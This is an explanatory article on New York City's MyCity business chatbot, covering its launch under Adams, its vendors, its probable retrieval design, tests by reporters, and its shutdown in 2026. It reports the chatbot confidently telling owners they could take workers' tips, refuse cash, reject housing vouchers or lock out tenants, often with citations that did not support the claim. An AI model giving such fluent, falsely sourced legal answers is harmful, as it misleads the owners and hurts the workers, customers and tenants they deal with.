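# The shutdown of New York City's MyCity chatbot

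## The chatbot, the people involved and the timeline

In the first days of February 2026, New York City took down the MyCity chatbot, an AI tool that had answered business owners' questions about city rules since the autumn of 2023. Zohran Mamdani, who had become mayor a month earlier, had called it an example of wasted money on 28 January. The chatbot drew attention far beyond New York because reporters found in March 2024 that following some of its answers would lead business owners to break the law, and because Eric Adams, then mayor, kept it online.

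While Mamdani was speaking about a $12 billion gap in the city's budget, reporters pressed him for something he would cut. He named the chatbot and called it "functionally unusable", according to the transcript in the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Details “Adams Budget Crisis”* (2026). His spokesperson, Dora Pekec, confirmed to The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom that investigates technology, that the city would take the tool down, but she had no date yet. Within about a week, the chatbot was gone and the city had put up a notice that its "beta test has ended", according to a 4 February update to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot*. In October 2026, eight months after the shutdown, Mamdani's administration proposed a separate rule on companies' customer-service chatbots, which Sundaram (2026) described in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*.

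### What MyCity was for

The chatbot was a small part of MyCity, an online portal that Adams announced in January 2022, his first month as mayor. Many low-income New Yorkers never receive benefits for which they qualify. Each program has its own application, asks for much the same documents, and sometimes requires a weekday interview, which can make the applicant lose pay. Adams wanted a "one-stop shop" where residents would enter their details once and agencies would share them. The portal would also suggest other benefits and hold them in a digital wallet. The *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025), by the NYC Comptroller, the city's elected financial watchdog, describes this plan and finds that most of it had not been carried out.

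MyCity opened in March 2023 with an online application for childcare assistance. Sections for business owners, job seekers and people looking for benefits came later. By October 2025 the city had spent more than $100 million on the whole project, through more than 120 agreements with about 50 vendors. Mamdani put the cost of the chatbot alone at around half a million dollars.

The business section also had a legal basis. The New York City Council's *Local Law 94 of 2022* (2022), sponsored by Council Member Julie Menin, required a single portal for small businesses from 1 November 2023. Owners had to be able to use it to find, submit and track every city permit and license application, and either pay outstanding violations or find a link for doing so. When a rule changed, the agency in charge of it had 30 days to inform the Department of Small Business Services (SBS), and SBS then had another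 30 days to update its guide for businesses.

The Council wanted forms that worked. The Adams administration added the AI chatbot, which the law does not mention. Two years after the law took effect, city auditors found that owners still could not apply for a license through the portal.

### Who ran it

Two city agencies shared the work. The Office of Technology and Innovation (OTI), headed by the city's chief technology officer, Matthew Fraser, ran MyCity and the chatbot. Adams had created OTI in January 2022 by merging the city's technology operations. The NYC Department of Small Business Services (SBS), under Commissioner Kevin Kim, provided the web pages that formed the chatbot's first content. SBS's *2024 Compliance Report for Local Law 94 of 2022* states that OTI handled technology purchasing for the business site and SBS supported the content.

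Outside companies helped build the chatbot. Fraser said at the launch that its interface came through Microsoft and its partnership with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. A year later, at a hearing on 30 September 2024, he told the City Council that OTI's own staff had led the concept and helped build the tool (citymeetings.nyc, *Development process and upgrades of MyCity chatbot*, 2024). The technology company Nuvalence worked with Kim's office. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reports that Nuvalence's co-founder, Rakesh Malhotra, said on a panel in March 2024 that Kim's team had always asked how to "get to yes", and that they worked through concerns without letting them slow the project.

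A wrong answer to a business owner was the joint product of SBS's web pages, an OpenAI model on Microsoft's cloud, and a tool that OTI ran.

### What Adams promised

Adams announced the chatbot on 16 October 2023, alongside a 37-step AI Action Plan for the city's own use of the technology. The press release, the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use* (2023), offered business owners "actionable and trusted information" from more than 2,000 city business web pages. The subjects included how to comply with codes and regulations and avoid violations and fines. Owners who ask whether something will bring a fine are usually about to do it or stop doing it, so they are likely to act on the answer.

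The NYC Mayor's Office's *Transcript* (2023) of the event shows that Adams went further in his spoken remarks, explaining why New Yorkers could rely on the chatbot's answers. He warned that an AI program searching the whole internet will pick up misinformation. At a meeting with chatbot users at Gracie Mansion, the mayor's residence, he said, he had learned that a city can restrict what the program searches. New York would limit its chatbot to information the city knew to be right, so it would give people "the accurate and correct information".

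In his demonstration, Kim asked the chatbot how to start a restaurant in New York City, and it produced a list of steps with links. He called it each owner's new executive assistant and told owners they would no longer need to search Google or go from page to page. But going to the page is how an owner would discover that an answer was wrong.

Reporters at the event asked how much the city had spent, and Fraser could not give a figure. They also asked why the tool was starting in English when a quarter of New Yorkers are not proficient in it, and Adams said other languages would follow. He also said the city would connect people to a human when the bot could not help them.

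Adams and Fraser had a larger use in mind for the chatbot than business advice. Fraser said that more than 70 percent of calls to 311, New York's general information and complaints service, are requests for information that require no action from any agency. If software could answer those, callers with a broken streetlight or a noise complaint would reach a person sooner. In testimony that citymeetings.nyc published as *Commissioner discusses business portal and chatbot functionality* (2024), Fraser called the small-business chatbot a first phase, a test in a "limited universe". He judged that the test had worked out very well, although the first reports of errors had appeared six months earlier.

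Kim had been just as confident on the March 2024 panel, shortly before those reports. He called the chatbot a "baby step" into AI and said that it had already earned people's trust and that a government could not risk losing such trust even once. The Markup published its investigation on 29 March.

### Language models, hallucinations and betas

The chatbot relied on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict likely next words. Given a question, the model assigns a probability to each word, or fragment of a word, that could come first in the reply. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the reply is complete. The reply tends to read well because it follows patterns in the model's training text, but the procedure does not check the reply against the law. The pick usually involves some chance, so two people who type the same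 question can get different answers.

A hallucination is a fluent statement by a model that is false or unsupported by its sources. The Markup's investigation, *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law*, contains a clear example. When reporters asked whether a restaurant could refuse cash, the chatbot answered yes and added that no regulation in New York City required businesses to accept it. The City Council had passed one in 2020. A restaurant owner could not tell from the wording that the answer was wrong, because correct answers appeared in the same confident tone on the same official city page.

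Adams's argument at the launch addressed only part of this risk. Restricting a chatbot to city web pages keeps out errors from other sources, but the model still generates its own sentences, and these can be false whether it has retrieved the right page or no relevant page at all.

A beta is software that its maker releases to the public while still testing it. The city used the label from the first press release, which gave the chatbot's makers some defense against criticism, since they had announced a pilot and said it would improve. But visitors to the page in early 2024 also read that the chatbot was "trained to provide you official NYC Business information", and a business owner with a question about tips or rent had more reason to notice "official" than "beta".

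The chatbot never lost its beta label, and OTI officials told the city's auditors in 2025 that they had no plans to move it out of beta testing. With no planned end, the test was hard to tell apart from an ordinary service with a warning attached, and New Yorkers used it as one for more than two years.

### From launch to takedown

Sources differ by a month on when the chatbot started. The city comptroller's auditors date the launch to September 2023. Fraser gave the same month, telling the Council in September 2024 that the business portal had opened "last September", according to citymeetings.nyc's *Launch and features of the MyCity business portal* (2024). SBS dates the site's launch to 16 October, the day of the announcement, and the Associated Press also gave October in *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024). Most likely, the site went online quietly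 in September and Adams presented it in October. Shaw-naé Dixon, a Staten Island restaurant owner who spoke at the October event, said she was already using it every day. That is consistent with a September launch, although she may have been one of the owners who tried it out beforehand.

The audience was modest for a city with more than 200,000 small businesses. By Fraser's count, more than 141,000 users visited the business site in the first year, and more than 19,000 people, roughly one visitor in seven, asked the chatbot a question.

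Fraser told the Council about the chatbot's main technical upgrade, a move from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to GPT-4. When Council Member Jennifer Gutiérrez asked when this had happened, he referred her to an associate commissioner, who did not know either. Fraser then agreed with Gutiérrez's suggestion that it had been that summer. SBS's compliance report lists two changes, to GPT-4 Turbo in May 2024 and to GPT-4o in June. At the same hearing, Fraser said that the chatbot would soon cover more than small business and that details would follow within a month, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Future updates and expansion of MyCity's chatbot capabilities* (2024). The expansion came the following March.

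- September 2023: The chatbot goes online with the MyCity Business site; Adams announces it on 16 October.
- 29 March 2024: The Markup publishes its investigation of the chatbot's wrong answers.
- May and June 2024: The city moves the chatbot to GPT-4 Turbo and then to GPT-4o.
- March 2025: OTI adds 311 content, which extends the chatbot to city services in general.
- 30 December 2025: The city comptroller publishes the audit of MyCity, including tests of the chatbot.
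- 28 January 2026: Mamdani names the chatbot as a saving, and his spokesperson confirms the plan to end it.
- By 4 February 2026: The city takes the chatbot offline.

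## How the chatbot produced an answer

For its March 2024 investigation, The Markup asked the chatbot whether employers may take a cut of their workers' tips. The chatbot answered yes, gave a short explanation and linked to a page on the city's business website. City documents record whose model wrote the text, which web pages the city supplied and which companies assembled the system, but not how the software picked the page it cited. The software most likely used retrieval, which means finding passages in a chosen set of documents and giving them to the language model to base its answer on. No known city or vendor document confirms this.

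### The model and its sources

A 2021 law requires New York's agencies to report each year on the algorithmic tools they use, and the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation (OTI) filed entries on the chatbot for 2023, 2024 and 2025. The 2023 entry, in OTI's *Summary of Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2024), lists Microsoft's Azure AI, a family of cloud services on which customers can run AI models, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The only input was the text a user typed. The output was text "with references", based on city content about business and some basic information about MyCity itself. In answer to the form's question about training data, OTI wrote that it was proprietary to the vendor. The city could list the pages it had supplied, but not the much larger body of text the model had learned to write from.

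At launch, the city's content came only from SBS, according to Government Technology's *NYC Releases AI Action Plan, Business-Focused AI Chatbot* (2023). In its response to the NYC Comptroller's auditors, OTI said this content included step-by-step guidance on opening and running different kinds of small business, information on local taxes, registration and licensing, and introductions to training programs and workshops. OTI also said that the business site gathered hundreds of regulations in one place. Even so, how-to guidance can easily leave out what an owner must not do, and a city website can leave out a state rule, such as the one on tips.

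The 311 articles added to this content in March 2025 cover subjects such as parking, garbage collection and permits. The NYC Office of Technology & Innovation (OTI) had already tried using 311's content with a language model once. For 21 days in 2024, people who dialed 211 could ask questions to an AI voice service that answered from that content, according to OTI's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2025).

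City staff could also steer the model through its prompt, the standing instructions it receives with each user's question. These might tell it to keep to city business, or to decline when it lacks the information. The NYC Department of Small Business Services lists "multiple rounds of prompt tuning and configuration adjustments" for April 2024, just after the first reports of wrong answers. In September 2024, Fraser told the City Council that the chatbot now alerted users when a question fell outside its use and pointed them to the disclaimer. By 2025 it had a stock refusal saying that it had no information and that its knowledge was "currently limited to New York City government topics".

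No staff member checked the chatbot's answers before business owners saw them. In its 2025 entry in *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation (OTI) classes the chatbot as "fully autonomous", the same class it gives to Google Translate on the city's website. OTI told the auditors that it reviewed the chatbot's responses every week, but people had already read them by then. To check an answer when they received it, owners had only the links. The city told users from the start to verify what they read, and after the investigation the chatbot's page asked them to check each answer against the "provided links".

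### Who built it

Fraser credited OTI's own staff with leading the work, with help from outside partners. OTI's entry for 2023 names the partners as Microsoft, which provided "cloud-based ChatGPT services", and Nuvalence, the "professional services vendor for implementation". This confirms that Nuvalence had a formal part in the project, as its co-founder had claimed on the March 2024 panel.

OTI's entries for 2024 and 2025 name EY, the accounting and consulting firm, instead of Nuvalence, probably because EY took over Nuvalence rather than because the city hired a new contractor. On 26 April 2024, four weeks after The Markup's investigation, EY (2024) announced that Nuvalence had joined its US business with a team of more than 140 people. When Council Member Gutiérrez asked in September 2024, Fraser said the chatbot still used its original vendor.

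She also asked whether OTI and the vendor split the maintenance evenly. Fraser first said they did, then said that OTI's team maintained the chatbot while the city paid for the vendor's licenses, some of which included support. He warned her that the city might change partners if it found a cheaper or better arrangement, according to citymeetings.nyc's *AI chatbot data collection and maintenance in MyCity* (2024).

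These accounts are compatible, since OTI could have directed the project while Nuvalence's engineers did much of the assembly. No published document shows how they divided the work, so it is impossible to say who designed the search or wrote the first prompt. OpenAI had trained the language model, and the city in effect rented it through Microsoft. Fraser said at the launch that the cost would fluctuate with use, as with any computing resource.

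### What happened to users' questions

The city's statements about whether it stored conversations do not quite agree. New York City's undated *MyCity Business FAQ* said that the chatbot stored neither users' questions nor its replies. However, Microsoft's Azure service logged both for up to 30 days to monitor for abuse, and prompts that the system flagged as harmful or illegal could lead to a review. Government Technology reported that, at the launch, the city said it would store conversations for 30 days, might review them to improve the tool, and would then delete them.

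Officials' later accounts of their own practice fit the launch version better. Fraser told the Council that the city collected the questions people asked, the accuracy of the replies, the number of people served and the areas of business involved. SBS lists a new system for classifying questions in August 2024, with a dashboard for the results. The city's auditors later received an OTI report that analyzed 48 user questions, so OTI staff could evidently read some of what users had typed. The FAQ may describe an earlier or later setup, or it may mean only that the chatbot kept no file on each user.

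The city did not connect conversations to users' MyCity accounts. Fraser said that it collected nothing to identify the person asking, and this matches OTI's entries. Users could still type a name or an address into the box, and from April 2024 the page asked them not to enter sensitive information. Without a link to accounts, the chatbot also had no access to anyone's dealings with the city, so it could not check, for example, whether a restaurant owner asking about a permit already had one.

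Fraser called the chatbot a "closed instance". He said the companies behind public AI services may keep refining their models with what users type, whereas New York wanted to control what went into its own. At the launch, he had said that the city "containerized" users' information so that no one else could access it. The FAQ answers "No" to the question of whether the chatbot was being trained on its interactions with people.

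The chatbot could not learn from its users, which protected their privacy and kept pranksters from teaching it nonsense. It therefore could not improve through use, although Adams had told the launch audience that it "becomes smarter and smarter and smarter". If a hundred business owners received the same wrong answer about tips, the next one could receive it too, unless city staff noticed and changed the content, the prompt or the model.

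### How retrieval works

In a typical retrieval system, the tip question would have passed through these steps:

1. Before anyone asks anything, software copies the chosen web pages and splits them into passages, often a few paragraphs long. It stores the passages in an index, each with the address of its page.
2. When the question arrives, the software compares it with the passages. A common method uses a second model, which turns any piece of text into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning. The software calculates how closely the question's list agrees with each passage's list and ranks the passages by that score. Many systems also count the words that the question and the passage share.
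3. The software takes the few passages with the highest scores and joins them to the operator's prompt and the user's question, making one long text.
4. The language model continues this text word by word, and the continuation is the reply. The software can add links because the index holds the address of each passage's page.

Organizations like this design because they can change what a chatbot draws on without retraining the model. If the city rewrites a page about sidewalk cafes, it only has to update the index. The design also gives users a source to open.

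Its main weakness is the score, which measures how similar a passage is to the question in subject and wording. A passage can score high without containing the answer. For example, a page about how to report tips is similar to a question about keeping them.

### The evidence that the chatbot used it

OTI came closest to describing retrieval in its entry for 2025, where it wrote that basic information about MyCity was "a much smaller aspect of the index" than business and 311 content. Search systems look up content in an index. In the same entry, OTI classified the chatbot's type of computation as "ranking". It classified two other tools built on large language models, a general-purpose assistant in the city's schools and a trial of Microsoft's Copilot, as "data transformation". If the chatbot ordered passages by relevance, that would explain the different label.

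The label is weak evidence, though, because OTI seems to have revised its categories in general. A year earlier, it had filed the chatbot under "data generation", along with Google Translate and the schools' assistant. All three changed category in the next report, although neither Google Translate nor the schools' assistant had been updated. In the 2026 report, OTI also named Azure AI Search, Microsoft's search product, as a component of a 311 app feature that suggests a complaint type from a photo. The chatbot's entry does not mention that product.

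The main alternative, that the city trained the model further on its own pages (fine-tuning), seems less likely. A fine-tuned model has no built-in record of which page a sentence came from, but the chatbot gave references. OTI would also have had city training data to report, and it reported none. The FAQ refers to information to which the chatbot "has access", which fits a search better than training. Fraser told the Council that the city wanted its models updated only with "content that we wanted it to learn", according to citymeetings.nyc. This can sound like fine-tuning, but he was probably using "learn" loosely.

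Retrieval was also an ordinary choice for a local government on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft says Montgomery County built its chatbot, Monty 2.0, with the same OpenAI service and Azure AI Search, which selects content from the county's knowledge base for each query. This design was available and fits everything OTI disclosed, but New York may have used a different one.

### What went wrong with the tip question

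Boing Boing, a blog that picked up The Markup's story, printed the chatbot's reply in full. The reply opens with a yes. It then cites the city's "Payroll and Tip Reporting information" for the rules that employers must report the tips employees report to them, and that employees who receive $20 or more a month in tips must tell their employer about all of them. The next sentence begins with "Therefore" and concludes that the employer may take a portion of the tips. The reply ends by referring the owner to the Payroll and Tip Reporting page.

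The two statements cover who must report a worker's tips to whom, so they don't support the conclusion about who keeps the money. State law forbids employers to take a cut of tips, and Boing Boing notes that the linked page doesn't address whether they can.

If the chatbot used retrieval, the reply suggests that its search found the right subject but the wrong page. Perhaps no page in the city's content stated the rule, in which case the search would have returned the closest match, unless the operator had set a minimum score. Or perhaps a page did state the rule, but the search ranked the payroll page above it. A question about employers, workers and tips shares many words with a page on tip reporting, while a page that forbids wage deductions might use quite different ones.

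Someone can fix a rule missing from the index by writing a page about it, but a poor match requires work on the search. Anyone with the index and a log of the passages the software retrieved could tell within minutes which fault had occurred, but the city has published neither.

Splitting a page into passages can also cause errors. If a web page states a general rule in one paragraph and an exception in the next, the software may separate them and retrieve only the rule. The model then receives a statement that is true for most businesses but may be false for the owner who asked. The tip reply shows no sign of this problem, since both of its statements about reporting seem intact.

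Whatever the search returned, the model could still have avoided the error. With only the payroll page to go on, it should have replied that the city's pages did not answer the question. Instead, it answered yes. A yes with a citation and a "therefore" is likely text to follow an employer's yes-or-no question and official material about tips. Putting the "Yes" first probably made matters worse, because the model generated the rest of the reply as a continuation of it and so produced the kind of reasoning that usually follows a yes. A prompt can instruct a model to decline in such cases, which prevents some errors, but the model processes the instruction as more text and does not always comply.

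The tip reply apparently drew only on a city page, as Adams had promised, and that page may have been entirely correct. The model added the false sentence, and the link made that sentence look better supported than it was. An owner who saw the citation had some reason to think that the city page gave permission, and would have had to open the page to learn otherwise.

A few days after its investigation, The Markup found a smaller error that probably has a similar cause. The city had just added a warning to the chatbot's page not to use its responses as professional advice. When reporters asked whether they could use the chatbot for professional business advice, it answered yes. The web page around a chatbot's text box is not part of the model's input, so the warning could not affect the answer unless someone had put it into the prompt or the index.

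### Why the same question could get different answers

Errors at separate steps add up. Suppose, using invented figures, that the search finds a passage with the right rule for 90 out of 100 questions, and that the model then reports the rule correctly 95 percent of the time. About 86 of the questions get a right answer drawn from the right text, and the other 14 get a refusal, a lucky guess or a mistake. The actual failure rate of retrieval-based legal assistants has to be measured, because it cannot be worked out from the mechanism alone. Neither OTI's response to the audit nor the auditors' findings sort the New York chatbot's errors by the step that caused them.

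Chance also affects which words the model picks. If the first word of a reply has a 70 percent probability of being "Yes" and a 30 percent probability of being "No," about seven owners in ten will get "Yes" and three will get "No." An operator can reduce the randomness so that the model nearly always picks the most likely word. This makes the answers more consistent but not more correct, since all ten owners in this example would get "Yes" even if the right answer were "No."

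Small differences in wording can change which passages the model receives before it writes an answer. The NYC Comptroller's auditors found in 2025 that typing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could change the result. The software processes the two spellings as different strings of characters, which can produce slightly different numbers and so a different ranking of passages. If the best passage is no longer among the few that the model receives, the chatbot may refuse a question it would otherwise have answered. Random choice could also have produced this pattern, and only repeated trials of each spelling would separate the two causes.

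A case from April 2024 shows how hard it is for outsiders to explain such differences. A tenant attorney had asked the chatbot whether New Yorkers can withhold rent when a landlord does not make repairs, and posted its answer, which was a firm no. The Markup's reporters then asked the question twice in identical words. Both replies differed drastically from the attorney's, and one included a disclaimer the reporters had not seen before, that the chatbot was an AI language model and not a lawyer. They suspected that the city was changing the tool while they tested it. They were probably right, since SBS dates its rounds of prompt tuning to that month, but random sampling could also explain some of the difference. In 2025, OTI told the auditors that it kept updating the data behind the chatbot, which is another possible cause.

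## What it told businesses and what the law says

The tip question was one of several that reporters at The Markup asked the chatbot before publishing their investigation on 29 March 2024. Two other nonprofit newsrooms published it with them: THE CITY, which covers New York, and Documented, which covers the city's immigrant communities. The article reported wrong answers on housing, workers' rights and consumer protection.

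### How the reporters tested it

The reporters typed questions that a landlord, restaurant owner or other employer might ask, such as "do I have to accept tenants on rental assistance?", and checked the replies against the law. The Markup reported that they found similar errors in other languages, but the article doesn't specify the languages or the number of questions.

A test like this can show that a tool gets basic questions wrong, but not how often, because the reporters chose what to ask. Leslie Brown, a spokesperson for OTI, responded that the chatbot had already given thousands of people accurate answers. She may have been right, since a chatbot that gets the law on tips wrong every time could still consistently list the correct permits for a bakery.

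The chatbot's answers about housing vouchers are the best evidence of how often it got a single question wrong. Under the federal Section 8 program, the government pays most of the rent for some low-income tenants, who have to find a landlord willing to take their voucher. The chatbot correctly told one Markup reporter that landlords in New York City must accept vouchers. But when ten Markup staff members each asked the same question, it told all of them that landlords did not have to.

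All ten replies were wrong, so the wrong answer was very probably the usual one, at least for that wording and at that time. But ten replies are too few to prove that the chatbot nearly always got this question wrong. If each reply had a 75 percent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, ten wrong replies in a row would still occur about 6 percent of the time. At 50 percent, they would occur about once in a thousand tries. An owner who asked a second time to be safe would most likely have seen the same mistake again and trusted it more. When Quartz, a business news site, asked whether landlords must accept tenants on rental assistance, however, the chatbot correctly said yes.

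Other people soon ran their own tests. Rosalind Black, citywide housing director at the legal aid nonprofit Legal Services NYC, tried the chatbot after hearing about The Markup's results and found two more errors in housing law. On 3 April the Associated Press asked the chatbot about firing workers, trash and food safety (Offenhartz, *New York City's AI chatbot*, 2024). The next day it was still giving wrong answers on cash and the minimum wage, according to Reuters' *New York City defends AI chatbot that advised entrepreneurs to break laws* (2024). A day later, the magazine Entrepreneur found that the city had corrected some of the answers The Markup had reported, but not those two (*New York's AI Chatbot Keeps Getting Facts Wrong*).

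The table sets eight of the errors beside the law as it stood in spring 2024.

| Question | Who reported the error | Chatbot's reply | What the law required | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May an employer take a cut of workers' tips? | The Markup | Yes | No: state Labor Law, section 196-d | Employers may count some tips toward the minimum wage; waiters may share tips with busboys |
| May a store refuse cash? | The Markup | Yes | No: Local Law 34 of 2020 | Bills over $20; most phone, mail and online sales; stores with a machine that turns cash into a prepaid card |
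| Must a landlord accept tenants with vouchers? | The Markup | No | Yes: city Administrative Code, section 8-107(5)(a) | Some two-family homes where the owner or a relative lives |
| May a landlord lock out a tenant? | Legal Services NYC | Yes | No: city Administrative Code, section 26-521 | A court's eviction order; a government order to vacate; people there for under 30 days without a lease |
| Does the law limit rents? | Legal Services NYC | No | Yes, for rent-stabilized apartments: Rent Stabilization Law | Apartments outside rent regulation |
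| Must an employer give notice of schedule changes? | The Markup | No | Yes, in fast food and retail: city Fair Workweek Law | Most other employers |
| What is the minimum wage? | Reuters | $15 an hour | $16 an hour from 2024: state Minimum Wage Act | Lower cash wages for some tipped workers |
| May a funeral home conceal its prices? | The Markup | Yes | No: Federal Trade Commission's Funeral Rule | None that changes the answer |

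Some of these replies would have been right a few months or years earlier. Stores could refuse cash until November 2020, and the minimum wage was still $15 when Adams announced the chatbot in October 2023. An owner using the chatbot to check whether an old rule still applied would have concluded that it did.

### Workers

Under New York State's *§ 196-d. Gratuities* (2024), no employer may "demand or accept, directly or indirectly, any part of the gratuities" that an employee receives. None of the exceptions makes the chatbot's answer right. The fuller text in New York State's *N.Y. Labor Law Section 196-D* lets a waiter share tips with a busboy, and lets a venue add a fixed percentage to a banquet bill as a gratuity if it distributes the money to employees. Employers can also sometimes count tips toward the minimum wage and pay a lower cash wage, which is known as a tip credit, but the tips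 still belong to the worker. A restaurant owner who had heard of tip credits might well have asked the chatbot about them, and its "yes" would have led the owner to take workers' tips illegally.

The chatbot also understated the minimum wage by one dollar an hour, which comes to $2,080 over a year of 40-hour weeks. An employer who relied on its figure could have unintentionally underpaid everyone on the lowest rate.

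The chatbot wrongly said that there were no regulations on telling staff about schedule changes. This is about right for a law office, but too broad, because the city's Fair Workweek Law requires fast-food and retail employers to give notice. A cashier who learns of a new shift too late may have to pay for childcare or miss the shift. The chatbot could have asked what kind of business the owner ran, or listed the industries with special rules.

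Offenhartz reported for the Associated Press that the chatbot suggested employers could legally fire a worker who complains about sexual harassment, does not disclose a pregnancy or refuses to cut their dreadlocks. The city's Human Rights Law, its main anti-discrimination law, protects workers in all three situations.

### Customers

When asked "Can I make my store cashless?", the chatbot replied, "Yes, you can make your store cashless in New York City", according to Engadget's *NYC’s business chatbot is reportedly doling out ‘dangerously inaccurate’ information*. But Local Law 34 of 2020 prohibits food stores and retailers from refusing cash or charging more to customers who use it. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Prohibition of Cashless Establishments* (2020) explains that the city wanted people with no bank account, or with little access to banking, to be able to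 buy food and other goods.

The law lets a store refuse bills over $20, and refuse cash for orders by phone, mail or internet unless the customer pays on the premises, according to the law firm Littler. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection says on its website that a store can also go cashless if it has a machine that converts cash to a prepaid card. A careful answer to the owner's question would therefore have been "no, unless you install such a machine". A shop can't avoid the rule by having customers order through an app. In later guidance, the department said that a parking garage violates the ban if it makes drivers pay through a mobile app even when they are standing in the garage.

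The city has fined 23 businesses for refusing cash, according to a New York Post report cited by PYMNTS, a news site about payments. The ice cream company Van Leeuwen alone was fined $12,750 across several shops. Nothing connects those fines to the chatbot, but they give an idea of what following its answer could have cost a business. A similar statewide law took effect on 21 March 2026, after the city had taken the chatbot down, and carries penalties of up to $1,000 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, according to PYMNTS's *New York Requires Retailers to Accept Cash Payments*.

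Entrepreneur also asked whether businesses have to post an item's total price, including any credit card surcharge, before checkout. The chatbot said no, although a law that took effect in February 2024 required it. Customers might have learned of the surcharge only at the register. Hidden funeral prices could do more harm, since a grieving family may have to choose within a day or two, with little chance to compare them.

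In the best-known reply, Offenhartz reported, the chatbot told the Associated Press that a restaurant could serve cheese that a rodent had nibbled, but should assess the damage and tell its customers. The answer probably endangered nobody, since a restaurant owner is unlikely to follow it, but it shows that the chatbot could fail on a question that needed no legal knowledge. On the same day, the chatbot also said that businesses could put out their trash in black garbage bags and did not have to compost. Both statements contradicted major city waste programs, and they were more likely to mislead someone because a shop owner could easily have believed them.

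### Tenants

Since 2008, New York City has barred landlords from turning away tenants because they pay with government assistance. *Lawful Source of Income Anti-Discrimination Laws as Applied to Rentals* explains that the city and state statutes both name Section 8 vouchers in their definitions of "lawful source of income". The city exempts only certain two-family homes where the owner or a family member lives, according to a housing rights leaflet from the NYC Commission on Human Rights. State law has a similar exemption, which the New York State Senate's *NY S06886* (2021) took away from owners who advertise in a discriminatory way. A landlord who lives upstairs from a single rental unit might therefore have been allowed to refuse a voucher, but the chatbot told all landlords, including owners of large buildings, that they did not have to accept them.

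The chatbot's answer about Section 8 tenants was wrong when The Markup tested it and would be wrong today, although the state's ban on refusing such tenants was disputed in court. New York's attorney general had sued a landlord in Ithaca, in central New York, for refusing Section 8 tenants, and a trial court held that the state's ban was unconstitutional. An appeals court agreed on 5 March 2026, according to Phillips Nizer's *New York Appellate Court Invalidates Section 8 Source-of-Income Requirement* (2026). On 23 November 2026 the state's highest court reversed those rulings, according to Brand (2026) in *New York’s highest court upholds key protection for low-income renters*. The case could eventually have weakened the city's ban too, but that ban was a separate law and remained in full effect even after the March ruling, according to the real estate site Brick Underground.

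Many people depend on this rule. About 123,000 households in the city use Section 8, and more than 60,000 use CityFHEPS, the city's own voucher program, according to Brand. Most of them have an apartment at any given time, but those who are looking cannot use their voucher until a landlord accepts it.

In Black's tests, the chatbot said that a landlord could legally lock out a tenant, which may be its most dangerous answer. Under section 26-521 of the Administrative Code, a landlord needs a court's eviction order or a government order to vacate before removing anyone who has signed a lease or has lawfully lived in the home for 30 days in a row. The New York State Unified Court System's *Illegal Eviction Law* reproduces this rule, and New York State's *N.Y. Real Property Actions & Proceedings Law Section 768* contains nearly the same one. An intentional violation of the city's rule is a misdemeanor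 and also carries a civil penalty of $1,000 to $10,000. Most of the chatbot's other errors would have cost someone money that they might later recover, but a family that is locked out has nowhere to sleep that night, even if a judge lets them back in the following week.

Black also got the reply that there were "no restrictions on the amount of rent" a landlord could charge. Many of the city's apartments are rent-stabilized, meaning the law limits what tenants pay. The answer could have led the owner of such an apartment to overcharge a tenant, and could have led a tenant to think there was no point in objecting.

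Housing answers were still unreliable two weeks after the investigation, although by then the chatbot was declining more questions. When Brick Underground asked on 11 April whether landlords had to accept vouchers, it said it did not know. Brick Underground also asked ten general questions about the services landlords must provide and got two correct answers and one that was partly wrong, according to its article *We asked NYC's chatbot our real estate questions* (2024). The partly wrong answer, about heat, gave the correct daytime minimum of 68°F but said the overnight minimum was 55°F and applied only when it was below 40°F outside. The law requires at least 62°F overnight in the heating season, whatever the weather. A landlord who followed this answer could have left apartments seven degrees below the legal minimum, and even colder on milder nights. The rest of the answer was detailed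 and correct, so the mistake would have been hard to spot.

### Whether anyone acted on the answers

No published report identifies a business that broke the law because of the chatbot, or a worker, customer or tenant who lost something as a result. The Markup wrote in its first article that it was hard to know whether anyone had acted on the false information, and nobody seems to have found a case since.

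Business owners did see wrong answers, though. Andrew Rigie, who heads the NYC Hospitality Alliance, a trade group for restaurants and bars, told The Markup that an owner had alerted him to inaccuracies, and told Reuters that he had heard from owners who were perplexed by the replies. These owners were probably the least likely to follow the advice, because they had noticed something was wrong. Anyone who believed an answer had no reason to report it to a trade group.

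A business could easily have followed the chatbot's wrong advice without anyone finding out. The city did not record who was asking, and said it deleted conversations within 30 days. A waiter whose boss started taking a share of the tips would see only a smaller payout, and a tenant turned away by a landlord would hear only that the apartment was gone. After a few months, even the owner might have forgotten that the idea came from the chatbot.

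Official complaints would not settle whether the chatbot led landlords to refuse housing vouchers. The city's Commission on Human Rights consistently reports that source-of-income discrimination is its most frequent complaint, according to Brand, but landlords were refusing vouchers long before the chatbot existed. An investigator would need to find a landlord who had asked the chatbot, believed it, and would otherwise have accepted the tenant.

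There are also reasons to think the damage was limited. Only about 19,000 people asked the chatbot anything in its first year. If one in a hundred asked about one of these rules, that would be 190 people. Some would have received a correct answer, some would have checked what they were told, and some were surely journalists. Employers also hear about wages and tips from accountants, payroll companies and their own staff. The number of people hurt may well have been small, perhaps zero, but the lack of a documented case is weak evidence that nobody was hurt, because so few cases could have come to light.

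### Effect and intention

The idea that the chatbot encouraged businesses to break the law comes largely from headlines, including The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence It's Encouraging Illegal Behavior* (2024). This is a fair description of what the answers could lead to, but it would be misleading if taken to mean that anyone wanted businesses to break the law. Reuters was more exact, describing advice that, "if followed, would entail breaking the law", and The Markup used a similar "if followed" in its January 2026 article.

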